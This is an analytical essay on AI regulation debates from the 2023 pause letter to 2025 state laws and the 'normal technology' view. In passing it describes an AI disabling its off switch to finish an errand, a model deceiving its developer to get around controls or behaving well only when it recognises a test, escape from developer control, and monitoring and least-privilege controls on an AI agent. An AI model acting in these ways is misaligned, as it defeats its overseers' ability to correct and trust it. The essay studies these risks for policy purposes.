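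Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because FLI had raised propaganda and job losses and had asked for liability. Their complaint is fairer as a criticism of the pause itself, since six months without a successor to GPT-4 would not have paid artists or improved conditions for the workers who filter models' output. They also argued that speculation about future catastrophes distracts from present harms. FLI replied that people can be concerned about both, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Neither side measured whether attention to extinction had reduced action on other harms.

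Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, opposed the pause in an April online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun describes delaying research as a new wave of obscurantism. He wanted governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but not research and development, because it produces the knowledge that makes technology safer.

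LeCun was certain that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He did not think that scaling up LLMs would achieve this, because they learned almost entirely from text and had a superficial understanding of reality. He thought the systems that did achieve it would have a different design, and that it was premature to discuss their safety in detail before that design existed.

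Ng doubted that competing companies and countries would agree to stop, and thought a law forcing them to stop would be terrible innovation policy. He argued that a pause would deprive education and health care of useful tools. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he added that six months would do little good when reaching AGI would take decades.

He also rejected FLI's main precedent. In the 1970s, biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments, then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Ng thought they had been right because governments cannot shut off an escaped pathogen, though they can order a company to shut down its servers.

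LeCun's distinction between research and products counts less against the pause than he suggested. He said in the same discussion that OpenAI's work on its GPT models was product development, not research, so a pause on GPT-4's successor would have mostly affected the kind of work he was willing to regulate. Ng's point about servers holds for a model that a company keeps to itself, provided somebody notices the problem in time, but not once people have copied the weights. The seat-belt argument is strongest against detailed safety rules for a future superintelligence. It has little force against rules for chatbots, because chatbots already existed and LeCun agreed that they needed to become more factual and controllable.

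An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun said that if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product. He said cars and aircraft had become safer through corrections after things went wrong, and he saw no fundamental difference between them and AI.

### Yudkowsky's case for a much longer halt

Writing in TIME on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. He thought FLI's moratorium was better than none, but refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, far more than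 the six months the letter proposed.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later clarified that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

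Yudkowsky had earlier doubted that delay would achieve much, but his plan is consistent with that view because it is meant to control both the chips and the groups that might catch up.

The plan is so severe because he is nearly certain of extinction, a claim the essay supports mainly with comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. A reader who thinks the risk is 5 percent might still want strict rules, but would have to weigh that risk against the chance that an airstrike starts a nuclear war. LeCun put the risk far lower, arguing that humans have a drive to dominate because they are a social species, and that machines would have no such drive. His argument does not rebut the coffee robot example, in which a robot with no wish to dominate anyone disables its off switch so that it can finish its errand.

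### What the signatories wanted

In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a university course, two MIT students asked early signatories why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26 percent), 21 through conversations and the rest through online forms.

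Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought it was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory had not read the whole letter. Some did want the pause, including Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, who thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

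They signed mainly to get attention. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Vardi valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

Nearly all of them worried that companies were rapidly releasing systems whose workings nobody understood. Andrew Barto, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't just build one and let the public try it. Others feared misinformation, better phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, military use, and people growing attached to chatbots. Most mentioned lost jobs. James Koppel, a programming researcher, was among the few whose main concern was extinction.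 He thought even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

All of them wanted some regulation but disagreed about how much. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted OpenAI to let others scrutinise its data and training, but did not want it to stop its work. Barto wanted strong rules for industry that left research free. Vardi and Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

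The sample cannot show what proportion of all signatories held any of these views, or what AI researchers in general thought. It includes only people who signed early and chose to reply, and it leans towards MIT. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its small size and bias. They also usually write "many" or "several" instead of giving a count. The interviews took place after weeks of public criticism, which may have made some people keener to distance themselves from the letter. But the study does show that signing the letter did not always mean supporting a pause. People who cite its tens of thousands of names as support for stopping large training runs assume that it did, which several of the best-informed signatories denied.

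### The overhang objection

Grace had been undecided about another objection, that slowing down now could make later progress more sudden. During a ban on large training runs, factories can keep making chips and people can keep thinking of better algorithms. When the ban ends, developers can use the accumulated chips and ideas at once. This build-up is called an overhang.

Suppose developers train a new model every six months, each with twice the effective computation of the last, and then pause for a year. Effective computation accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. The numbers are invented, and the current model's effective computation is set to 1.

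| Month | No pause | Pause, while chips and algorithms improve as before | Pause, while they improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | No new model | No new model |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

If chips and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the pause does not delay the level 4 model, and nobody gets to learn from a level 2 model first. If the pause also halves the rate of improvement, for instance because investors buy fewer chips when nobody may use them for a large training run, developers reach every later level six months late and skip none. A shorter pause causes a smaller jump. Over six months the inputs would only double, which is one ordinary step in this example.

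*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research would suffer too. It predicts a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas about alignment become orthodoxy because researchers lack the evidence to refute them. This would matter more in a long pause than in a short one, because researchers in 2023 still had GPT-4 to study. Sébastien Bubeck, whom Struckman and Kupiec describe as a senior OpenAI employee, said "We have no idea" when Stuart Russell asked him whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own.

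*We're Not Ready*, on the same forum, treats the overhang as a reason to care about how a pause works. It argues that an American pause would be bad if it came by executive order, with patchy enforcement, no effect on chips or algorithms, and a good chance that the next president would cancel it. A strong moratorium might help, partly because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. The essay offers both judgements with little confidence.

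Yudkowsky's proposal was one answer to the problem, since its falling cap would offset better algorithms and its chip controls would limit the hardware. FLI had asked governments to track large stocks of computing power, but not to limit them. A pause could also be worthwhile despite a jump if developers used it to develop safety methods that worked on the larger model, though nobody could guarantee that they would succeed, especially in six months.

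The objection assumes that extra computation makes models much more capable. People who share Marcus's doubts about scale should worry less about a jump in capability, but they also have less reason to want a pause on training. Limits on deployment avoid the build-up of unused chips because training continues, but they can cause a different kind of jump if models improve for two years inside a company while hospitals and schools see none of the intermediate versions.

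### Marcus's proposal to the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an executive from IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three reforms in plain English. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines, and then a nimble agency to monitor systems after deployment. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) reported that this agency would also be able to recall systems found to be flawed.

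Marcus (2023) gave more detail the following month in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large deployment would have to submit a safety case. Outside experts would evaluate the system and could demand more data or further safeguards, as in a clinical trial or academic peer review. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and licences and watermarks would help trace a harmful output to the company responsible. The same principle would apply to driverless cars and large fleets of robots.

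This proposal fits Marcus's premises better than the pause did. The duty depends on how many people a system will reach, not on how much computation was used to train it, so it would cover an unreliable model of any size. It would not cover what a company does with a model before release. The proposal would need a definition of "large-scale" and a way to handle a model that starts as a small research release and then spreads.

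The comparison with medicines is imperfect. A drug trial tests a fixed substance on patients with a particular condition, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes and its maker may change it every few weeks. Reviewers could test particular uses, such as medical advice, and require a new review after major changes, but the work would grow with the number of uses.

Marcus had signed the letter and LeCun had attacked it, but both wanted rules on products and freedom for research. Marcus, however, wanted companies to make a case for safety before a wide release, while LeCun would stop a product after a trial had revealed harm. The choice between these approaches could determine whether anyone acted on a slow or subtle harm, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, before millions of people were using the system.

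### Six months later

No general pause took place. In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead rapidly. By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The institute said in its newsletter that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Max Tegmark, its president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, and that competition had locked executives into a "race to the bottom".

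Axios credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. The letter probably helped, but ChatGPT was alarming people at the same time, and nobody can separate the two effects.

One project, GPT-5, did appear to be delayed. Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training it and had no plans to do so for the next six months. Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, found this ironic, since GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter had proposed to pause. Altman gave no reason for the delay, and it may have had nothing to do with the letter.

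## 2023 to 2025: laws on uses and laws on models

While companies kept training larger models, legislators in the European Union, California and New York debated whether to regulate the uses of AI or the models themselves. The EU regulated both. California nearly imposed strict duties on the developers of large models, then settled for requiring disclosure, and New York largely copied California.

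### Regulating applications instead of research

Before ChatGPT existed, Yann LeCun said in an interview in The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology".

The argument for regulating uses rather than models starts from the fact that harm depends on context. In the late 1980s, for example, LeCun began developing convolutional networks, a method of image recognition. By 2023, he told a US Senate committee, they had become the dominant method in driving assistance, medical image analysis and software that reads printed text (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). The same kind of network can pick out faces in a crowd. In 2021 the EU's data protection agencies called for a ban on using AI to identify people in public places, as Solar Daily reported. Legislators today can ban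 that use without restricting medical image analysis, whereas restricting the method itself in 1988 to prevent surveillance would also have held back tumour detection.

The argument seems even stronger for an LLM, which has thousands of uses. Anyone who writes a safety standard for the model has to guess what those uses will be, or hold all of them to the standard of the most dangerous one. The agencies that oversee medicines, cars and banks already know what tends to go wrong in their fields. LeCun told Wired that companies using AI in an industry would have to follow that industry's existing rules, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. Andrew Ng relies on the same reasoning when he complains that a pause would deprive schools and hospitals of useful tools, since a limit on a model stops good uses along with bad ones.

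Rules on research also favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and auditors when a university laboratory or a start-up often can't. LeCun therefore expected such rules to leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which he thought would be the real disaster, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for that outcome. In October 2023 he called it "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, which cites the Financial Times. He told the senators that open models let many more people test a system and find its weaknesses. LeCun's employer, Meta, published its models' weights and would have lost from limits on doing so, while the companies he accused might have gained from them.

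### Where the principle runs into trouble

Suppose that Northfield's model, Heron, sometimes invents drug doses. Each hospital can test for this before using Heron, but only Northfield can retrain the model and fix the fault for all of them. When a fault comes with the model, a duty on the developer costs less than a duty on each of its customers, and it also protects patients whose hospital tests badly.

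A rule on uses also works only if users obey it. A hospital has a reason to obey, because it could lose its licence. But someone who asks Heron for help in attacking a water plant is already breaking the law, and one more prohibition won't deter him much. Any protection has to come from the model's own safeguards, control over who can use it, or the water plant's defences.

Published weights are a harder case, because no regulator can recall them once a harmful application appears. LeCun partly allowed for this when he told the senators that not every model can or should be open. Someone then has to decide before release which models to keep closed. Most of the applications don't exist at that point, so the decision must rest on tests of the model. In the same testimony, LeCun welcomed common standards for transparency and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those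 standards would apply mainly to developers, so he was closer to the supporters of model rules than his slogan suggests.

The principle also relies on a distinction between research and application, but Heron is doing both when it writes training code for its successor. If a defender of the principle calls that work an application and regulates it, he is regulating AI research, which the principle is supposed to protect. If he calls it research, nobody outside Northfield controls it, however much authority Heron has over the company's computers.

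Rules on applications are still best suited to harms that arise in a particular setting, such as when a loan-screening system treats some applicants unfairly. They work poorly for dangers that come from the model itself, or that arise before anyone outside the developer has used it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts most uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans some, including manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities and scoring them unfairly. It classes others as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk category includes uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Lighter duties require companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic media. Most other uses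 carry few specific duties or none.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, however they are used. With some exemptions, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the developer must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so this duty begins before release.

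The rules apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a list by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses |
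| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material; duties to mark synthetic content for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems |
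| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. As a result, the EU can already enforce its duties on models, while most of its rules on sensitive uses have yet to start, which is nearly the reverse of what LeCun recommended. A bank that screens loan applicants with Heron has until December 2027 to comply.

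The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Northfield had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million.

Who enforces the transparency rules and the bans depends on who built the system. The Commission's AI Office handles a chatbot that Northfield builds on its own model. If another company builds a product on Heron, a national authority usually handles it. If a fault in Heron shows up in twenty companies' products, many authorities could therefore be handling cases of it before anyone connects them.

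### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models themselves. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation to train. It would also have covered a new version of such a model if fine-tuning (further training) took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

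The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before it started training Heron, Northfield would have needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. It would then have had to assess Heron before releasing it or using it internally for anything beyond training or evaluating Heron itself. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, Northfield could not have released Heron or used it in that way. This wording appears to cover using Heron to help develop its successor, which California's later law regulates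 much more lightly.

Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would have had to identify their customers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

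Supporters thought these demands were modest. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June version of the bill, said that the assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. It also said that no existing model came close to the threshold, since the most advanced had used about a tenth of that computation. The bill created no licence and put no cap on training. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page arguing for the bill, said that developers could still publish a model's weights if they tested it and reasonably judged it safe enough. The committee also quoted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which said that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

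The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, as *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported, and OpenAI opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The committee supported the bill but raised one of the best technical objections to it, which concerned fine-tuning. Under the bill, the original developer would remain responsible for modified versions of a model until somebody had added nearly a third as much computation as the original training used, but a model's behaviour can change after far less. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), begins to change how its models behave. That is roughly one part in 65 million of the data used to train GPT-4, which was about 13 trillion tokens according to leaked figures that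 may be inaccurate. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version below the bill's threshold.

The final bill replaced the June version's "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more realistic duty. A company that published its weights would still have had to consider what strangers might do to them. This burdened open models, but it reflected the danger of releasing them. A developer that cannot tell whether its model will remain safe after an inexpensive modification has reason to be cautious about a release it cannot reverse.

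### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems, and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

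He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

Newsom was right that training computation is only a rough measure of danger, especially because developers have found ways to improve models without larger training runs. But if small models can be dangerous, a law should cover more models, so the bill's narrowness is an odd reason to have no such law. His complaint about settings repeats the applications principle, which is poorly suited to the dangers the bill targeted. Someone could seek help with a biological weapon from an ordinary chatbot, in a setting nobody would class as high-risk.

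### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to regulating by size had evidently not been decisive. It may have mattered less once the duties were lighter, because an imprecise threshold does little damage if crossing it mainly requires a developer to publish documents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It can be penalized for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about the risk. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar.

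| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Before release | Assess and safeguard; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Internal use | Same assessment as for release | Summaries to the state, usually every three months | Summaries to the state, usually every three months |
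| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's original bill was harsher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, saying its broad duties were not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

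New York kept some features that California lacks. A new office in its financial regulator will administer the law and can write further rules. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The required information is mainly names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the office does not gain a general power to refuse a model because it is dangerous, as it might under a licensing system.

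In both states, a company largely writes the standard it has to meet. A cautious developer that makes detailed promises risks a penalty for breaking them, while a vague framework is easier to follow. The laws limit this problem by requiring a developer to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when a company weakens its promises, but whether it keeps them is harder to see. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

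The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap, because many near misses that a regulator could learn from would go unreported. SB 1047 would have required Northfield to report a theft of Heron's weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, such a theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and loss of control has a similar condition. Northfield would have to report Heron deceiving it to get around its controls only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

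The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Members of Congress proposed federal rules in 2026.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

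Supporters of a pause wanted time to gather the evidence that Newsom wanted before regulation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the related problem of how quickly society should adopt a very productive technology while still learning whether it is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old, safe technology or a new one. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but it might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it may be unable to switch back (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Society doesn't know at the start whether a disaster will happen, but learns gradually.

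In this model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Waiting has value because a sector that has not yet adopted the technology can still avoid the damage if the technology proves harmful. More surprisingly, it can be best to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. This happens when the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity.

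A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a disaster causes a permanent loss that starts at 1 unit a year and grows with the technology. People discount the future at 5 percent a year, so they value 1.05 units next year about as much as 1 unit now. If the technology grows by 2 percent a year, all the losses together are worth 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 units today. At 4 percent growth, they are worth 1 ÷ (0.05 − 0.04), or 100 units, so the possible loss triples. The benefit given up by waiting one more year changes much less, because it is roughly that year's benefit, and the later benefits will still be there if the technology turns out to be safe.

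Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) uses the same term, the discount rate minus the growth rate, in its formula for how much potential damage a sector can tolerate. Faster growth also has an opposing effect, because it makes the new technology more attractive compared with the old one. If the potential damage is small, this effect can be the stronger one, and faster growth can justify faster adoption.

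Companies that don't bear the full cost of a disaster will adopt AI too quickly. A tax on AI would help, but a single rule for every sector generally isn't enough, because sectors where damage would be severe and hard to reverse should wait longer than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the favoured policy as a tax combined with restrictions on use in particular sectors.

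The model therefore gives LeCun some support, since the right speed depends on where people use the technology. It also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on predicting superintelligence. It supports a pause on training less strongly, because it takes the technology's growth as given and covers only how fast to adopt the results. It also assumes that a sector can avoid the damage by not adopting the technology. That holds for a hospital worried about false diagnoses, but rejecting Heron does little to protect the hospital if a thief uses a stolen copy to attack its computers.

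### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Gans (2024) discusses how uncertainty over harm should affect AI adoption and describes Acemoglu and Lensman's result as a precautionary motive for delay. That motive is strongest if people will learn about the danger while they wait. The following example is not from either paper, and its numbers are invented.

A technology can be used for two periods, and full use earns 10 in each. The technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case full use does irreversible damage of 100. After the first period, people know whether it is harmful and stop using it if it is, unless only use can reveal this and nobody has used it.

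| Choice in period one | Value in period one | Expected value in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | −2 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at one tenth of full scale | 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 7 |

Full use now is a bad choice in every case. The trial is worth 7 whether time alone or only use reveals the truth. If time alone reveals it, waiting is worth 8. If only use reveals it, people who waited know no more in period two than they did at the start. Full use would then have an expected value of −10, so they should leave the technology alone and end with 0.

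Two people can agree on how likely and how large a harm would be and still disagree about a delay, because they expect to learn in different ways. Laboratory work on existing models may produce better methods for inspecting models, without any wider release. It is much harder to find out in a laboratory whether doctors will stop checking a system's advice after six months of good answers. LeCun holds that cars and aircraft became safer because people corrected them after things went wrong, which assumes that people learn mainly from use.

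The trial does well here partly because we assumed that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the damage. That assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a danger that a single copy could cause, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. If the trial risked the full damage of 100, it would be worth 1 − 20 + 8 = −11, and never using the technology would be better.

A trial can also miss the harm. Suppose it fails to reveal a fraction *m* of harmful technologies, and people go on to full use whenever they notice nothing wrong. Each mistake then causes a loss of 90 in the second period, so the trial is worth 7 − 18*m*. If it misses more than about 39 percent of harmful technologies, people would do better not to use the technology at all. The fraction *m* is larger if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, or if a reporting law leaves out near misses.

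## 2025: the case for resilience and the case for prohibition

The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 mainly require developers to describe their own precautions. People who expected superintelligence soon thought this was far too little, and the laws did not address the views of people who thought the idea of superintelligence was confused. Both groups set out complete policy programmes during 2025.

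Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wanted AI development to continue while societies built up resilience, which means limiting harm through many defences across society, no matter who has the technology. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Such a ban is an extreme form of nonproliferation, which limits harm by restricting who can build or obtain the technology.

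### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because even when researchers invent a new method quickly, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work before it has much effect on society.

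One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a different reason. Productivity barely improved for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before electric motors helped much.

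Even popular software spreads more slowly than it seems to. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

That figure is now more than two years old, and adoption has been very uneven. Regulators, wary customers and settled habits slow adoption much more in a hospital than in a company such as Anthropic, where, according to Amodei, AI already wrote most of the code in 2025, and where the people who invent a method can use it the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption comes mostly from outside such companies, so it does little to show that AI will be slow to take over AI research.

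In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor corrected some misreadings of the essay. They had not meant that AI's effects would be mundane or predictable. For instance, few people had foreseen that chatbots would apparently worsen some users' delusions, and AI-driven election manipulation had not happened in the way many had predicted. They also thought their argument would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, because many of the limits on a system's power are outside the system. Marcus and LeCun, by contrast, doubted what deep learning or LLMs could do.

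### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more of it than their distant ancestors, with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who are using AI, not with people working unaided. They doubt there are many important tasks at which AI will pull far ahead of such people, as it has at chess. They predict, for example, that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

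Researchers can test those predictions, but the comparison behind them assumes that AI tools work for the people using them. Planning software that works against a general does not make him stronger, and he may not find out in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They want to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they think other fields of engineering already offer many ways to do it. Suppose a bank lets Heron, Northfield's fictional model, pay its suppliers. If an employee had to approve every payment, she would soon be approving them without looking, or the bank would lose business to a less careful rival. The bank could instead use controls that don't depend on Heron being aligned. It could audit Heron on old invoices before using it, and again every few months. It could let Heron pay known suppliers but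 not add new ones or see the payroll, which follows the security principle of least privilege. Monitoring software could refer unusual payments to a person, and a circuit breaker could stop all payments if the day's total passed a limit. The bank could also hold each payment for a day so that staff could reverse it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect little from training a model to refuse harmful requests. A fraudster can ask for a persuasive email without mentioning fraud, and the request will look like one for ordinary marketing. Email filters and browser warnings have a better chance of stopping the attack because more of it is visible at that stage. For biological weapons, they would put the main defences where someone tries to buy the materials.

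The bank's controls work because the bank decides what Heron can reach. They work less well if Heron can find flaws in them, and they don't restrict a copy that a criminal runs on his own computers. For that case, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on stronger defences everywhere else and on defenders who also have good AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to settle the question. Asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the misalignment scenario because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible might steal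 them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This is a weaker answer to the fear that a machine will behave well only while people are checking, especially now that models can more often tell a test from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and say better AI will also help people detect it. They may be right, but a risk that is speculative in their sense can still deserve expensive precautions, just as a 2 percent chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep watching YR4.

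### Why they prefer resilience to nonproliferation

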